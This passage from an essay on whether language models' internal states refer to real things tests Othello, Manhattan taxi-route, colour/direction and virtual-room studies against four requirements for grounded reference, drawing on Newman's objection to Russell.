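### A well-formed answer can be wrong

The third requirement is that the referent determines whether an output is right, so a well-formed output can still be wrong. In most of the Othello experiments, the rules of the game determined this instead, because a predicted move was right if it was legal.

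Williams asks us to suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, the news hardly spreads, and nobody retrains a language model that learned the old capital. When someone asks the model for the capital of Poland, it answers "Warsaw". The answer is grammatical and is still the word most people would write next, but it is false.

Whether the model has failed depends on its task. Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, derives that task from the model's training history. "Warsaw" remains a success for a model trained only to predict text, but it is a mistake for one also trained on people's ratings of how honest and helpful its answers are.

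A model trained only to predict text might still use the facts as an intermediate step. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for instance, it could work out the real capital and then give a different one. Williams proposes an experiment to detect this. Australia's capital is Canberra, but writers may mention Sydney with Australia more often. Researchers could edit a model's activations to match either the real capitals or the patterns in the text more closely, and see which edit improves its predictions more. Nobody could run a similar experiment on random Othello games, because the record always matches the board.

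### Newman's objection

Even if a model met these three requirements, it could still be unclear what its states are about. The problem is older than language models. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that people can know only the structure of things that nobody perceives. Newman (1928) replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that knowing only their structure would amount to knowing almost nothing about them.

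Two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired off so that related members of one correspond to related members of the other. Newman gives the example of a map of a group of people, with a dot for each person and a line between each pair who know each other. The map has the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people.

Suppose four people are in a ring and each knows only their two neighbours. A lemon, a spoon, a bicycle and the Moon can have the same structure, because we can define a relation that holds between the lemon and the spoon, the spoon and the bicycle, the bicycle and the Moon, and the Moon and the lemon, and between no other pairs. We could do the same with any four things. So if all we know about some unseen things is that *some* relation gives them this structure, we know only that there are four of them.

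Newman argued that it is easy to find relations that are more than lists of pairs, so Russell could not answer him by saying that a list is not a real relation. For example, if four objects are named a, α, β and γ, "denoted by letters of different alphabets" connects the first object to each of the others. Russell would then have to say that only *important* relations count, but we cannot compare the importance of relations if we know nothing else about them. Newman concluded that people must know at least one relation directly, and suggested what he called causal proximity, roughly that two events are next to each other in space and time.

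Newman's objection applies to probes too. If researchers could match activations to board positions in any way they liked, almost any network that gave different positions different activations would "encode" the board. In practice they restrict the match, for example to weighted sums. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) replies to Newman that a match is far from trivial once the relations are properly restricted. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, also rejects the charge of triviality, in defence of Russell's original view. The Othello results support the reply about restricted relations. Linear probes did badly when discs were classed as black or white and very well when they were classed as "mine" or "yours", so their success revealed something about the network.

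But a nontrivial match can still fit two domains equally well. "Lies in a line" and "adds up to 15" are both ordinary relations, and they have the same structure. The fourth requirement is therefore something that settles which of several formally equivalent domains is meant.

One way to settle it is through use. Rats have place cells, neurons that are each most active in a particular location, and the connections between these cells mirror the layout of the rat's surroundings. Williams describes models in which a rat uses this match to plan a route. A maze on another continent might have the same layout, but the rat's success depends on how well the cells match the maze it is in. The history of the records might also settle it, as might a few examples that connect symbols to things. Each domain below relies on at least one of these three.

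### A scribe who makes mistakes

A small change to Othello is enough to meet the first three requirements. The following example is invented, and its numbers are calculated, not experimental.

Black opens with d3, and White replies with c3, e3 or c5. Both players choose at random among their legal moves, with equal probability. A scribe records the game, but 10% of the time miswrites White's first move as one of the other two legal moves, each equally likely. The scribe records all other moves correctly.

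Suppose the record reads "d3 c3 f5". White's three replies were equally likely to begin with, so we only need to compare how probable each one makes the rest of the record. Black has four legal moves after c3 and five after e3, including f5 in both cases, but f5 is illegal after c5.

| White's actual move | Scribe writes c3 | Black plays f5 | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c3 | 0.90 | 1/4 | 0.225 | 95.7% |
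| e3 | 0.05 | 1/5 | 0.010 | 4.3% |
| c5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

White almost certainly played c3, but there is about a 4% chance that the disc went on e3.

The scribe must have made a mistake in the record "d3 c3 f6", because Black can't play f6 after c3. Black can play f6 after either e3 or c5, with a probability of 1/5 in each case, so the two moves are equally likely. The reader knows that the record is wrong but still has one bit of uncertainty about White's move, compared with about a quarter of a bit for the other record.

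Black's next move exposes a mistake like this about 78% of the time. Otherwise, the record shows a legal game, but not the one that was played.

These records meet the first requirement, because "d3 c3 f5" can come from two different boards. They meet the second because White's actual move affects both what the scribe writes and what Black can do next. They meet the third because "d3 c3 f5" is well formed and may be false.

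Training a network on many such records would encourage it to represent the real board as well as the written one. After "d3 c3", its best prediction gives f6 a probability of 2%, although f6 is illegal if the record is right. After "d3 c3 f6", the network would predict later moves better if it stopped representing a disc on c3. Researchers who had filmed the games could check whether it did.

The records do not meet the fourth requirement by themselves. Since the scribe treats both wrong moves alike, a full collection of records would fit a reflected board equally well, as ordinary Othello records do. A computer could also produce the records by choosing White's move, sometimes writing down a different one, and continuing the game from the move it chose. The "actual move" would then be a number in memory, as a hidden card was in the simulated poker hands. The records have an outside referent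 only if somebody played the games, which is a fact about the records' history.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

A street map describes a city that exists independently of any game. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on routes through Manhattan in the same 2024 study that introduced the Connect-4 example. Each record consists of a starting intersection, a destination, a list of compass directions such as north or southwest, and an end marker.

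The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. A state consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination, so there are about 21 million states. Every turn leads from one state to exactly one other. The records therefore have the same formal structure as those of a game, with a street map in place of the rules.

Vafa and colleagues made three collections of routes, none of which records the path a taxi drove. The first contains the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides from early 2014. The second also takes its endpoints from real rides, but they simulated traffic by randomly lengthening the streets before computing the shortest routes. The third contains random walks and uses no taxi rides.

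The networks appeared to do very well. Nearly all their predicted turns were legal, and they produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of new pairs of endpoints. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. Linear probes also identified the taxi's current intersection in more than 90% of cases.

The researchers then tested longer continuations. For their compression test, they took two routes to the same intersection with the same destination, had the network generate up to 30 continuations of one, and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. A single rejection counted as a failure. For a second test, they took two different states and measured how many of the continuations that distinguish them the network could identify. They also ran both tests on Li and colleagues' Othello networks.

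| Training records | Treats the same state alike | Distinguishes different states |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% |
| Championship Othello | 0% | 27% |
| Random Othello | 98% | 100% |

Random records produced better results than purposeful ones in both domains, perhaps because they cover more unusual situations.

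Detours had a similar effect. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn the network rated least likely, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10% of turns, it fell to 6%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes about half the time with three quarters of its turns replaced.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. They kept the real intersections in place and added a false street only when a route required one. The map for the random-walk network had streets that ran in impossible directions, such as one labelled northwest that headed east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were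 "very far from recovering the true street map".

That conclusion now looks too strong for the random-walk network. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a faithful map in its activations. They could read 99.6% of intersections from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the activations to put the taxi at an intersection next to its destination, the network usually chose the turn that would finish the journey from there. When they inserted an intersection and gave the network a turn, the correct next intersection became more active for 76.6% of streets.

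According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network makes illegal turns because it loses track of where it is on the map. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and on long, unfamiliar journeys the signal for the current intersection weakens until the signal for a wrong one can replace it. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns, so many of these mix-ups still lead to legal turns. When the researchers kept reinforcing the correct position, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined from the compression test, the network placed both routes at the right intersection, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test.

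In the networks trained on shortest routes, the same method could reliably read only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, so the original verdict seems closer to the truth for them. Later work has improved on these results. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains from adding layers. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), networks did better on the compression test after training to predict several tokens at once.

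If the random-walk network has a map, is it a map of Manhattan? The second requirement is met indirectly, because the records depend on a map that people made of the streets. The first is met only in part. If the city closed a street after the researchers downloaded their map, Manhattan would change and the records would not. But the researchers graded every answer against the map that had produced the routes. A network that correctly treated the street as closed would have scored lower, as would a probe that matched the real Othello board.

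The third requirement raises a subtler difficulty. "North" is a well-formed output, but it is wrong where the city has no street leading north. A board game with 4,580 spaces could have rules that allow exactly the same moves, and in that game "north" would be wrong only because the rules forbid it. Beckmann and colleagues would have found the same map if the records had come from that game.

The reason to say the network has a map of Manhattan is that the data came from Manhattan. Any reason to make a similar claim about the random Othello games is much weaker, because the causal chain behind them ends in a program's memory.

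### Learning which way is north

The formal structure of compass directions doesn't determine which way is north. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) give the example of being lost in the woods. Once you know where north is, you also know where south is. But if someone points east and tells you it is north, you will confidently take west for south.

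"Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces" tested whether language models could work out the rest of a set of directions or colours from a few examples. The models were four versions of GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3, all trained on text alone. Each direction example was a grid of zeros with a single 1, followed by a word for the 1's position, such as "northeast". Each colour example was a name with its RGB code, three numbers that set how much red, green and blue a screen shows.

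In one test, the examples covered part of a domain, such as north, east and northeast, and the questions covered the rest. A rotated version shifted every direction or colour by the same angle, which preserved the relations between the words. A random version shuffled the words, which destroyed these relations. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy when only its first answer counted.

| Words tested | Original | Rotated | Random |
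|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up and so on | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |

The scoring was generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". Most of the smaller models did no better than picking a direction word at random. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

The results for the rotated worlds are the most relevant to grounding. GPT-3 did about as well in them as in the original worlds, so it hadn't just memorized which code goes with which colour. It had learned relations between the words from text and used the examples to line them up with the grid. A few examples can therefore show whether the words refer to a domain or its reflection, as pointing to the real f5 would in Othello.

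However, the examples connect words only to more text, such as an RGB code or a 1 in the top row of a grid. Under Coelho Mollo and Millière's classification, this is relational grounding. Once the model has the convention, the grid also contains everything needed to answer the question, so the first requirement fails. Because a rotated world was as good as the original, the standard for a right answer came from the prompt, not from actual colours or directions.

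### A dax in a virtual room

In *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020) gave words something to refer to besides text by training an agent, a program that acts on what it perceives, in a simulated 3D room. The agent received images and short sentences, and it could move around and pick things up.

Each episode had two phases. In the first, the agent explored a room with three household objects, such as a cup, a teddy bear and a vase. When it looked straight at one, it received a sentence such as "This is a dax". The program then shuffled the objects and gave an instruction such as "Pick up a dax". The agent earned a point if it lifted the right object and held it up briefly. If it lifted a wrong one, the episode ended.

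The researchers reassigned the nonsense names at random in every episode, so a dax might be a cup in one and a teddy bear in the next. The agent had to remember which word had gone with which object a minute earlier, because it couldn't rely on names from previous episodes.

The two best designs succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 33% for choosing at random. Both had a memory that could store words and images together, and were also trained to reconstruct what they had just seen and read. Without this extra training, they did no better than chance. An agent trained with 20 objects was almost as good with objects it had never encountered. When it had to pick up a different object of the same kind as the one it had been shown, it succeeded 55% of the time, and 88% after training on this task.

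This experiment comes closest to meeting all four requirements. The sentence "Pick up a dax" stays the same while the dax changes from a cup to a bear. The name the agent receives depends on the object it is looking at. If it lifts the wrong object, it fails because of a fact about the object, even though the action was well-formed. If "dax" and "blicket" were swapped, the sentences alone would fit just as well, but what the agent saw would determine which object each word meant.

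The program that simulates the room is, as a whole, a closed formal world too. It consists of positions in a computer's memory and rules for changing them, and no real teddy bear affects what happens there. But the words still differ from Othello moves, because the objects they refer to would be in the room even if the program never named them. A robot in a real kitchen would meet the requirements without this complication.

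Training also strengthened whatever states helped the agent pick up the right object, so those states have a function that concerns objects, as Coelho Mollo and Millière's account requires.

### Comparing the domains

In the table, "history" means that the records alone don't settle which domain is meant, but how they came about may settle it. "Partly" marks the cases discussed above, where a domain meets a requirement only to some extent.

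| Domain and possible referent | Can differ while the record stays the same | Affects the record | Can make a well-formed output wrong | Something settles which domain is meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Othello games: the position | No | Yes, in the program | No | No |
| Championship Othello: the board in the hall | Only if the record has a mistake | Yes | Yes, but nobody checked | History |
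| Sellers' log: the street corners | Yes | No | No | History |
| Simulated poker: a hidden card | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chess games: a player's strength | Yes | Yes | Yes | History |
| Othello with generated pictures: the position | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Miswriting scribe: White's actual move | Yes | Yes | Yes | History, if people played |
| Manhattan routes: the streets | Partly | Yes, through the map | Partly | History |
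| Grids and colour codes: directions and colours | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Virtual room: the objects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by seeing and lifting |

The sellers' claims don't describe the corners, so they can't be wrong about them. The poker row shows why the fourth requirement is necessary, since a hidden card meets the other three.

The "history" entries depend on a theory of reference like Coelho Mollo and Millière's. If reference depends only on the model's current states and abilities, these entries become "no".

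### What the three views would say

People who think that game pieces refer to nothing should accept the taxi study as a replacement for Othello. An intersection's name refers to a real place, just as "Sirius" refers to a real star, so T, the claim that the tokens have outside referents, is close to certain for Manhattan. Better probes can therefore raise the probability that a network's states refer to streets. They may still have doubts about routes that no one drove, but records of actual drives would remove those doubts.

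Someone who regards a game as a small world will probably object to the first requirement, because a network's states could be about an Othello position even if the moves determine that position. On this view, Othello, the virtual room and Manhattan are increasingly independent worlds, and a network could refer to things in all of them. The objection is fair as a point about reference, which is why the requirements apply only to tests. The fourth requirement remains a problem for this view, because its defenders still have to explain why the network's states are about discs rather than dominoes.

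If rules of use are enough for meaning, the fourth requirement is irrelevant for "knight". GPT-3's success in rotated worlds would also show that it had much of the meaning of "north", namely its relations to "south" and "east". But the use of "north" also includes what Sellars called moves into and out of language, such as setting off in the right direction. Of the domains in the table, only the virtual room tests both kinds of move, since the agent has to get from an object to a word and from the word back to the object.
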